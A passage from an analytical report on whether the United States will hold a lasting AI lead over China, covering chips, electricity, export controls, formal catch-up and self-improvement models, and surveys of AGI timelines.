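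Memory is probably the first of these obstacles that China will overcome. Futurum puts China only one generation behind. It says the Chinese company CXMT is shipping in 2026 what South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, and plans the next generation for 2027. However, 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Both reports can be right if CXMT can make the memory but not yet in large numbers.

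Manufacturing will improve more gradually. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers (the discs from which dies are cut) a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Progress in lithography is the hardest to put a date on, because even once a prototype EUV machine existed, a factory that ran it profitably would still be years away. Wang thinks Chinese chips will take at least another decade to compete with the leading American ones, "possibly far longer", but he gives no calculation. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expected the first Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's H100 to arrive in late 2027, five years after the H100.

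Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, and developers who switch must rewrite code written for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes its V4 model as reportedly trained on Huawei chips, while Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. DeepSeek may have used both kinds at different stages, so V4 isn't good evidence that Chinese developers can manage without Nvidia.

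### Electricity

China's advantage in electricity is as large as America's in chips. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54. Wang writes that China has 39 nuclear plants under construction and the United States has none.

China's AI industry needs very little of this new capacity. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, all 2.8 million H100-equivalents would draw about 4 gigawatts, less than 1% of what China added that year. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, but even three times as much would be less than 3%. Qian also points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, so the national total is a poor guide to what is available for AI.

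Electricity could matter more by slowing the United States down. The International Energy Agency, cited by SAN, estimates that American data centres may need about 9% of the country's electricity by 2030. Wang reports that candidates who campaigned against data centres won Senate or governors' races in states including Texas and Ohio in November 2026. If American companies could not power all their chips, the ratio of American to Chinese usable compute would shrink without any progress in Chinese chipmaking.

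### Export controls in 2026

US export rules have changed repeatedly since October 2022, when the United States banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, and the US government banned those too, some in 2023 and another in 2025. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a chip better than anything China makes. Under the rule that followed in January, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers, which AI Frontiers estimates could be as many as 2 million chips. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so 2 million of them would have raised ChinaTalk's total for China by 70%.

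China then issued a directive in January 2026 to block H200 imports, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, which also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had sold none to China by 22 April. McGuire had modelled exports of 3 million in 2026. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are normally used for games and design and fall just under the legal limits.

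Renting remained the largest channel. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One case suggests that companies could avoid this problem by carrying the data by hand. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

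On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s, which is tiny for a developer of frontier models. Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition for existing arrangements, ending in about February 2027.

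The rule may not last in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it contradicts the government's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that officials had previously asked Congress for the power they now claim to have. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Rush Doshi, a former White House official quoted in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, thinks that controversy drove the decision, in which case the rule could be dropped as quickly as it was introduced.

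Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have idle capacity. These are the first signs that restrictions on renting have delayed Chinese models, but they concern one company and a few weeks, and the 90 days had barely begun. Nvidia probably contributed by telling data centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

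### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls give China both a reason to build the industry that Washington wants to hold back and a protected market for it. Eye on China reports that Chinese companies supplied less than 10% of the country's AI chips in 2020 and 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from over 95% to under 60%. Before the controls, Chinese laboratories had little reason to choose worse domestic chips and rewrite their software. Now they have a reason, and every laboratory that switches to Huawei gives it revenue and experience.

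The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country's self-sufficiency also rises when it can't import. Suppose a country buys 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones. If export controls cut the foreign chips to 15 and the domestic industry still supplies only 10, self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 40%. Chinese output did grow, but the percentage alone doesn't show by how much.

Anthropic replies that China committed enormous sums to chips years before the controls, through programs such as Made in China 2025, and that its chipmakers are still stuck. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow self-sufficiency, though the executive wants to buy them. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that imports would slow it, since Chinese officials apparently thought American chips would take sales from Chinese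 ones.

Both effects are probably real but work at different speeds. Chip controls reduce Chinese laboratories' compute immediately, while developing an EUV machine takes many years, even with extra money and customers. The first effect clearly matters more for a forecast to 2028. The second could matter more by 2036, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether it will.

### From a compute ratio to months

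If the compute that the leader uses for training grows *g*-fold each year, a follower with 1/*R* as much has what the leader had *t* years ago:

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

At fivefold growth a year, a fivefold lead in computing power equals one year of growth, and a 25-fold lead equals two. McGuire gives a slightly lower growth rate, 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so the same lead equals more months of growth.

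| Compute ratio | Months at 4.2-fold growth | Months at fivefold growth | Months at 13-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| 11 to 1 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| 16 to 1 | 23.2 | 20.7 | 13.0 |

At fivefold growth, China should be 14 to 21 months behind, but the measured lag is only about six.

Shared knowledge probably explains part of the difference. The researchers whom 80,000 Hours cites estimate that a ratio of 16 should put China 13 months behind "on computing power alone". That corresponds to growth of about 13-fold a year. One way to reach that rate is to count better methods as extra compute. If developers need 2.6 times less compute each year for the same result, fivefold growth in compute has the effect of 13-fold growth. A Chinese laboratory that learns the new methods quickly can match last year's American model with far less compute than the Americans used.

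Distillation may also help explain why the measured lag is shorter than the chip ratio implies. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half the remaining gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures agree because the lag depends on the logarithm of the chip ratio, so cutting the ratio from 16 to 4 halves the lag. But halving the predicted 13 months gives 6.5, which is the measured lag, so the estimate leaves no room for gains from Chinese engineers' efficiency. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes efficiency as a main focus of Chinese laboratories, and some models may also score better on tests than in real work, so distillation probably closes less than half the gap.

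The ratio between two countries' chip totals can also differ from the ratio between their largest training runs. In the earlier invented example, Avonia has 8 million chips and Brevia has 1 million. Avonia has several competing laboratories and hundreds of millions of users, so its best laboratory trains its largest model on only 2% of the country's chips, or 160,000. Brevia's best laboratory uses 8% of its country's chips, or 80,000. At fivefold annual growth, the national ratio of 8 to 1 equals a lead of 15.5 months, but the 2 to 1 ratio between the training runs equals a lead of only about five months.

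The American total is indeed spread out like this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's supply, which it has to use both to train models and to serve its users. It's less clear that China concentrates its compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. For small companies like these, the ratio between laboratories is at least as large as the national one, and it is even harder to explain how close they are to the frontier without efficiency or distillation.

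"Training compute" has also become harder to define. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. The later stages, in which models practise tasks and get feedback, rose from 5% to 55%. Growth rates measured on earlier training runs may therefore no longer apply.

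The national ratio is more useful for estimating how much work a country's AI can do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees. With ten times the compute, the United States could run about ten times as many of them, even if the Chinese ones were equally capable. Measurements of the lag between models would not show this advantage.

The formula also gives the compute ratio that would put China "far behind", with a lag of 24 months. If compute were all that mattered, the ratio would have to be 25 to 1 with fivefold annual growth. If distillation and other shortcuts kept halving the lag, it would have to be 625 to 1, far beyond any estimate of the actual ratio between the two countries. The new limit on renting would have a much smaller effect. Losing all the rented chips in ChinaTalk's count would add about three months to China's lag at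 the same growth rate.

If China were cut off from both American chips and American models, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would drift towards 50 to 1, the ratio of what the two countries make. That implies a lag of 29 months, or 18 if China still learned new methods quickly, which is close to Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months for 2028. But China would keep the chips it already has for years, and enforcement would have to be nearly perfect, so a lag of that size by 2028 still looks unlikely.

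### How far ahead chip projections can be trusted

Projections for 2027 and 2028 deserve some confidence because chip companies design products and reserve factory space years in advance, and a new factory takes years to build. Nvidia has published projected specifications for its chips to 2027, and Huawei has done so to 2028. Huawei would still be far behind even if McGuire's quantities contained large errors.

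The quantities are still uncertain. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, public estimates of Huawei's production for that year ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. Forecasters also disagree about whether the gap is growing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15%, which makes the gap roughly 5 to 1, and forecasts that this ratio will hold through 2027. McGuire expects the American hardware advantage to grow.

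There are no roadmaps after 2028, and converting a compute ratio into months of lead also becomes unreliable. Ten years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute almost ten million times, which no likely supply of chips, money or electricity could support. When growth slows, the same ratio corresponds to a longer lead. If compute only doubled each year, a ratio of 7 to 1 would correspond to 34 months instead of 14. However, better methods would then account for more of the progress, and they are easier to copy.

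A forecaster in 2016 projecting the chip gap to 2026 would have needed to foresee the American export ban, Nvidia's modified chips for China, the rental business in Malaysia and Beijing's refusal to buy the H200. Similar surprises before 2036 could include a Chinese EUV machine, a kind of AI that needs different hardware, or a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

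## Formal models of whether a lead grows or shrinks

A chip ratio measures, at best, the size of a lead at one moment. To predict whether the lead will be larger in 2036, a forecaster needs a theory of how the leader's progress affects the follower. Several researchers have written such theories as equations. They disagree mainly about how fast a follower can copy the leader and whether better AI makes the next improvement easier or harder to find.

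### A follower that invents and copies

In the simplest catch-up model, the leader's capability rises at a constant speed. The follower's own research moves it forward at a fraction *r* of that speed, and copying, which includes distillation, reading papers, hiring people and stealing secrets, closes a fraction *d* of the remaining gap each month.

Suppose Avonia gains 1 point a month on some index. Brevia gains 0.3 points a month from its own research, plus 10.6% of the gap. When Brevia is 10 points behind, it gains 1.36 points a month and catches up a little. When it is 3 points behind, it gains only 0.62 points and falls further back. The two countries move at the same speed when the gap is 6.6 points, which at Avonia's pace is a lag of 6.6 months. In general, the lag settles at

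lag = (1 − *r*) / *d*

so *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.106 give 0.7 / 0.106 = 6.6 months. Halving *d* doubles the lag to about 13 months. These inputs are only illustrative. The 0.3 is invented, and the 0.106 comes from a model that nobody has fitted to data on real copying.

The result is close to the six-month lag that testers measure today, but this isn't evidence for these inputs, because many other pairs of values fit equally well. For example, if *r* were 0.7 and *d* were 0.05, the lag would be exactly six months. The effect of chip controls would differ greatly between the two pairs, though. If the controls halved Brevia's own research speed, its lag would grow to 8 months with the first pair and 13 months with the second.

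The formula also limits how far a follower can fall behind. Even a country that did no research of its own would trail by at most 1/*d* months, where *d* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If *d* is 10.6%, that limit is 9.4 months. A steady lag of 24 months would require *d* to be below 4.2%, however few chips the follower had. In this model, chip controls can't leave China far behind unless they also slow copying.

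Copying alone can't put China ahead either. China can take the lead only if its own research is faster than America's (*r* above 1), and the Americans could then copy from it.

The lag would also take time to respond to a change in policy. If *d* halved overnight, the first Brevia would need about 13 months to get halfway to its new lag, and after two years it would be 11.4 months behind. That is just below Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months for 2028, even though a permanent halving of all copying is a very strong assumption.

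A constant 10.6% does not fit the historical record well. China's lag peaked at 14 months. The French company Mistral can freely buy American chips and download Chinese models, but its lag had reached about 16 months by April 2026. Both lags exceed the 9.4-month limit. Releases come in jumps, which explains some of this, but *d* also seems to differ between countries and change over time. Copying also requires chips and skilled people.

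### Li Gan's model

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a richer version to study whether two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In Gan's model, capability is a number *F* that runs from 0, where AI fully automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would cover this distance in 18 months at full speed. The follower's capability *F*<sub>B</sub> changes at the rate

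d*F*<sub>B</sub>/d*t* = *a* e^(*γt*) 10^(*F*<sub>B</sub>) + *δ*(*F* − *F*<sub>B</sub>)

The first term is the follower's own research. It grows as the follower's compute doubles every year and as its AI gets better at research, which makes the work ten times as fast at *F* = 1 as at *F* = 0. The second term is copying, where *δ* plays the role of *d*. Copying stops if the follower takes the lead.

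Gan chose *a* and *δ* to match two figures: the follower starts six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted completely. The difference between these figures determines how much the follower relies on copying. If it did everything itself at a constant speed, it would need just six months to cover six months of the leader's progress. A copier slows down as it approaches a halted leader, because there is less left to copy. At constant speeds, the time it needs is

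*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader halts. For *T* to be twice the original lag, *u* has to be about 3.9, which means that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying. Gan's full model gives a similar figure of 81%, with *δ* at 10.6% a month.

The 81% therefore follows from the two chosen figures, and nobody has measured it. Both figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by a group that writes AI scenarios. It put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The first estimate agrees with outside measurements. The second has no published derivation, and no frontier country has ever halted, so there is nothing to check it against. The share of copying is also sensitive to the first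 figure, ranging from 94% with a four-month lead to 58% with an eight-month lead.

The 81% figure may be too high. By Gan's own calculation, the follower's research in this calibration is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about 6% to 20% of America's compute. Chinese laboratories would have to use their chips very badly to match the calibration, and they have a reputation for using them efficiently.

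Gan also considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months rather than six, because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. If neither country stopped and the two were otherwise identical, the follower would stay six months behind. The 4.4 months is therefore not an estimate of the lag China would have if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

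In one of Gan's scenarios, which is relevant to predictions of a Chinese lead, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower overtakes after a year, but the leader still reaches *F* = 1 first, in month 39.6. Once in front, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability. This result depends on the 81% figure, so a China that relied less on copying might well keep a lead it gained this way.

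Gan does not report how the calendar lag changes when both countries race at full speed, but it can be calculated from the published parameters. By the time the leader reaches *F* = 1, the lag has fallen from six months to about five, while the capability gap has grown about elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.65. That lag is well below this report's threshold for China being far behind, yet the leader would have AI better than any human scientist while China's was only about a third of the way there.

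### AI that speeds up AI research

The gap grows in Gan's model because AI helps to build its successors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, explains that this feedback begins when a model fully automates software engineering. Because much of AI research is software engineering, such a model speeds up the research that produces the next one. People who expect a decisive American lead usually have this feedback in mind, and Anthropic's forecast of a lead that is still growing in 2028 also relies on it.

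Feedback leads to runaway growth only under some conditions, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to train a model of a given capability. It has been rising for years. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has since fallen by a factor of 700.

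More efficient algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Economists measure such effects with elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% increase in one thing raises another by 0.5%. With no growth in compute or staff, progress keeps accelerating if

*e*₁ + *e*₂*e*₃ > 1

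Here *e*₁ is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *e*₂ is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *e*₃ is the effect of efficiency on capability. In most industries *e*₁ is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. Suppose *e*₁ is 0.4 and *e*₃ is 0.5. If *e*₂ is 0.8, the total, *e*₁ + *e*₂*e*₃, is 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes better at research and *e*₂ rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and each improvement makes the next one come proportionally faster.

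Eth and Davidson (2025) had earlier examined the most favourable case for runaway growth, in which AI does all the research, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. In this case, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the research effort, so growth runs away if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. They consider runaway growth quite possible, even with a fixed number of chips. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden guessed that the resulting explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

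Runaway growth widens a lead measured as a ratio of efficiency, even if the lead measured in months stays the same. Suppose Brevia follows exactly the same path as Avonia, six months later, and Avonia's software is 36% more efficient at the start. The table shows the ratio of Avonia's software efficiency to Brevia's over time, for three values of the total elasticity. In the last column, Avonia's efficiency would become infinite in month 36, which is impossible for any real technology, so the final rows show only the direction of change.

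| Months from now | Total elasticity 0.5 | Total elasticity 1 | Total elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 12 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.56 |
| 24 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 2.25 |
| 33 | 1.18 | 1.36 | 9 |
| 35 | 1.18 | 1.36 | 49 |

Brevia is six months behind in every cell of the table. Self-improving AI therefore doesn't make a follower fall further behind in time unless the follower is also slower at the same stage. If Brevia copied nothing and its research ran at half Avonia's speed at every level of efficiency, it would reach the runaway point 48 months after Avonia instead of six. America's advantage in compute could produce this kind of difference, and copying would reduce it.

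Another Forethought essay, *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), applies similar reasoning to whole economies. The leader's share of world output stays the same if every economy grows at the same constant rate, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, as in the last column, the largest economy can end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. This is one of the clearest proposed routes to a decisive lead. But it works only if the acceleration spreads from software to factories, mines and power stations, and continues until the leader is overwhelmingly larger. It probably also requires that other countries neither get the technology nor use force to stop the leader.

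### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress has reached the threshold at which it sustains its own acceleration. They found that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. At the recent American pace of 14 points a year, a 9% effect multiplies research productivity by a little over three each year, while a 15% effect would multiply it by about seven.

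They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger. This is a much weaker objection to the runaway argument than it may seem. The 9% relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, who may overestimate the benefit, and the 15% depends on uncertain figures for past progress. The two are close enough that AI could cross the threshold well before 2036, and the researchers do not rule out that it will do so in the near future.

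The bottlenecks in the model are better evidence against a large lead. AI researchers still need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If research can't go faster without more experiments, smarter AI will help less and less. The leader would then depend on its chips again, and its lead would grow only as fast as its compute advantage.

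Another bottleneck is that AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total compute needed falls by almost half and then stops falling until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". A spurt could give the leader a temporary advantage in efficiency, which the follower could erase by learning the same technique.

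AI could also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Computers can check quickly whether a program runs faster, but not whether a military plan or a new drug will work. An American laboratory might then have far more efficient software than its rivals without the United States gaining much power over China.

Revenue can also reinforce a lead. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which train better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is happening at individual companies. The loop currently favours the United States, because American AI companies earn far more than Chinese ones. It could widen the American lead even without runaway growth in software, although governments can weaken it. For example, Beijing could pay for Chinese chips even if Chinese laboratories made no profit.

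Outsiders may find it hard to tell when runaway growth has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of models. AI could pass that point before anyone saw progress speed up. Progress could also be very fast while the number was below 1, for example because companies were buying enormous numbers of chips. A few months of rapid American progress would therefore be poor evidence that a lead had become self-reinforcing.

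### Why a lead might shrink

The main argument for convergence is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that models from developers with small compute budgets will therefore approach the performance of the best ones, even if the richest companies increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

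Their argument starts from the way developers train language models to predict the next word. The average error falls as compute rises, but it can't go below a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The error above that floor is roughly proportional to

*C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is training compute and *α* is a small number. Suppose *α* is 0.15 and Avonia has ten times as much compute as Brevia. If Avonia's error above the floor is 1, Brevia's is 1.41. Once both countries have a thousand times as much compute, the errors are 0.35 and 0.50, so the gap has shrunk from 0.41 to 0.15.

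Brevia still has a tenth of Avonia's compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, Brevia remains 17 months behind. With diminishing returns, each month of lead becomes worth less over time, rather than more as it does with runaway growth.

Convergence can also be too slow to matter by 2036. If Avonia's compute grows fivefold a year while Brevia's only doubles, the gap in error rises from 0.41 to about 0.55 after three years. It takes ten years to get back to where it began. Gundlach and colleagues may be right about where things end up, and an American lead could still widen for most of the period that forecasters care about. (Avonia could not really keep up fivefold growth for ten years, so the true path would probably converge sooner than this.)

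The model's other weakness is that it covers a shrinking part of AI development. It assumes that developers train on a fixed body of text, but by one estimate that stage now accounts for only a small share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. Nobody has shown that the later stages, in which models practise tasks, approach an error floor in the same way. Small differences in error can also matter a lot in long tasks. An agent that fails at 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that fails at 2% completes it 13% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues reply, citing benchmark data, that differences in training error do capture important differences in ability. That is reasonable for exam questions but less convincing for long tasks such as a 32-step cyberattack.

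Better algorithms help followers too, because they reduce the compute needed to match old capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of how fast this requirement falls. The last column of the table shows how long a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to match the leader's present model if it learned all the new methods but bought no more chips.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Months to match the leader's present model |
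|---|---|---|
| First training stage, small models | 1.5-fold | 68 |
| First training stage, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 30 |
| First training stage, older estimate | 3-fold | 25 |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 22 |
| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 12 |

On most of these estimates, even a follower with no new chips would reach today's frontier within about two years. This is strong evidence against a permanent monopoly on any fixed capability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw. It is weaker evidence against a lasting lead, because the leader also uses the new methods. The first two rows, from a separate study led by Gundlach, weaken the argument for convergence because they suggest that new methods help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a follower with few chips would benefit less from the same methods.

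*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, by the Beijing researchers Qian and Liu (2025), is more optimistic about China. It simulates the economic output of both countries, not the lag between their frontier models, and finds that China could converge with the United States or partly surpass it. In the simulation, AI capability follows an S-shaped curve in each country and levels off at the same maximum, so the American lead in capability has to disappear eventually. Qian and Liu also set a higher growth rate for China (0.38, against 0.30 for the United States), based on how quickly Chinese people adopted the internet between 2001 and 2011. With these inputs, China's capability curve crosses the American one in about 2032. The crossing follows from the chosen growth rates, so it should not count as evidence that China will catch up.

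### The dispute over a durable lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a legal scholar at Peking University, disputes the assumption that governments can gain a lasting lead by removing safety rules. Abiri argues that AI is a form of software and that its "capabilities spread like wildfire". The main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri argues that if an advantage lasts only months, it makes no sense to give up safety permanently to get it.

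Percentage gaps are weak evidence about a lead, but the catch-up equation supports part of Abiri's argument. When the lag has settled at six months, every new American capability reaches China six months later, and the United States is still always six months ahead. Abiri is therefore right that each advantage is short-lived, but that doesn't show that the lead as a whole is. American models have held first place on Epoch AI's index since 2023.

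Someone who expects a growing lead can reply that six months is enough if AI research accelerates, and that the leader can make copying harder. American companies release their best models to the public, which lets Chinese developers distil them. If a company kept its best model for its own research, those developers would have no public answers to copy, and *d* would fall just as the model began to speed up work on its successors. Gan's model excludes this possibility because *δ* is constant throughout the takeoff.

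But secrecy requires good security. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so China could steal the most advanced AI right after they build it. A stolen model would bring China almost level at once, however fast American research had been. The group therefore suggests that the United States might end up with a larger lead if it slowed its AI development while rushing to improve security. Slower American development would also leave Chinese companies with less to distil.

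Copying may not keep speeding up as the gap widens. In both Gan's equation and the simple one, a follower twice as far behind copies twice as much each month, which is why the lag always settles. But a real follower has a limited number of engineers and chips with which to use what it learns. Suppose Brevia can absorb at most 0.5 points a month, on top of the 0.3 it gains from its own research, while Avonia gains 1. Brevia then falls another 0.2 points behind every month, and the lag keeps growing. Starting from six months, it would reach 24 months after seven and a half years, within the horizon of most of these predictions. If Avonia's pace doubled and Brevia's stayed the same, the lag would reach 24 months in just under three years.

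Europe's growing lag suggests that copying has limits like these. China has so far kept up much better, and its laboratories could use their own AI to absorb American methods faster as the models improve. Automated research might speed up invention in both countries and copying in China, in which case the lag might change very little.

The two sides therefore disagree about two quantities that researchers could in principle measure. A 24-month lead depends mostly on how far *d* falls, or on whether copying hits a ceiling. A shorter lead could still be decisive, but that depends mostly on whether the total elasticity of AI research rises above 1 and stays there. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that would help measure this elasticity and that companies could publish without giving away secrets, such as their spending on experiments and the share of technical advances that comes from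 AI. To forecast the lead, researchers would also need these figures from the Chinese laboratories.

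## Surveys and forecasts of when AGI arrives and who will lead

Many predictions of a decisive lead assume that AGI, or something close to it, will arrive within the decade. Estimates from surveys and forecasters of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 range from about 10% to well over half, and much of that spread comes from different definitions of AGI. Even someone certain that AGI will arrive by then needs separate reasons to think that one country will be far ahead and that its lead will be decisive.

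### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The most detailed recent forecast comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), who answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

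The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2047.

The dates apply only to the 80% of futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the individual experts' products. If the chance rises steadily from zero in mid-2026 to 20% in 2039, it reaches about 15% by the end of 2036.

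The question is about what the panel will agree on, so AGI could exist for a while before the panel recognises it. An earlier question from the same project had a worse problem, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Panelists predicted what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", but the organisers treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% even though they think the probability of rapid progress is 0%. The organisers corrected the wording of their report but maintained that their main findings held. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists give the probability that a majority will agree.

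The words "commercially available" in the panel's definition matter more for predictions about national leads. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, an American laboratory could have AGI for months before the system met the panel's definition, and its lead might matter most during those months.

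### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them.

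The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance has moved much closer:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

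Jeffrey Ding's complaint that AGI always seems to be two years away is fair about some forecasters, but the researchers in these surveys, if they were wrong, predicted AGI too late. Their predicted date came 27 years closer over eight years.

Other respondents estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. The gap makes little sense, because a machine that is better at every task should also be better at every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers do not know why it is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps people asked about "tasks" imagine writing a report, while people asked about "occupations" imagine replacing a nurse.

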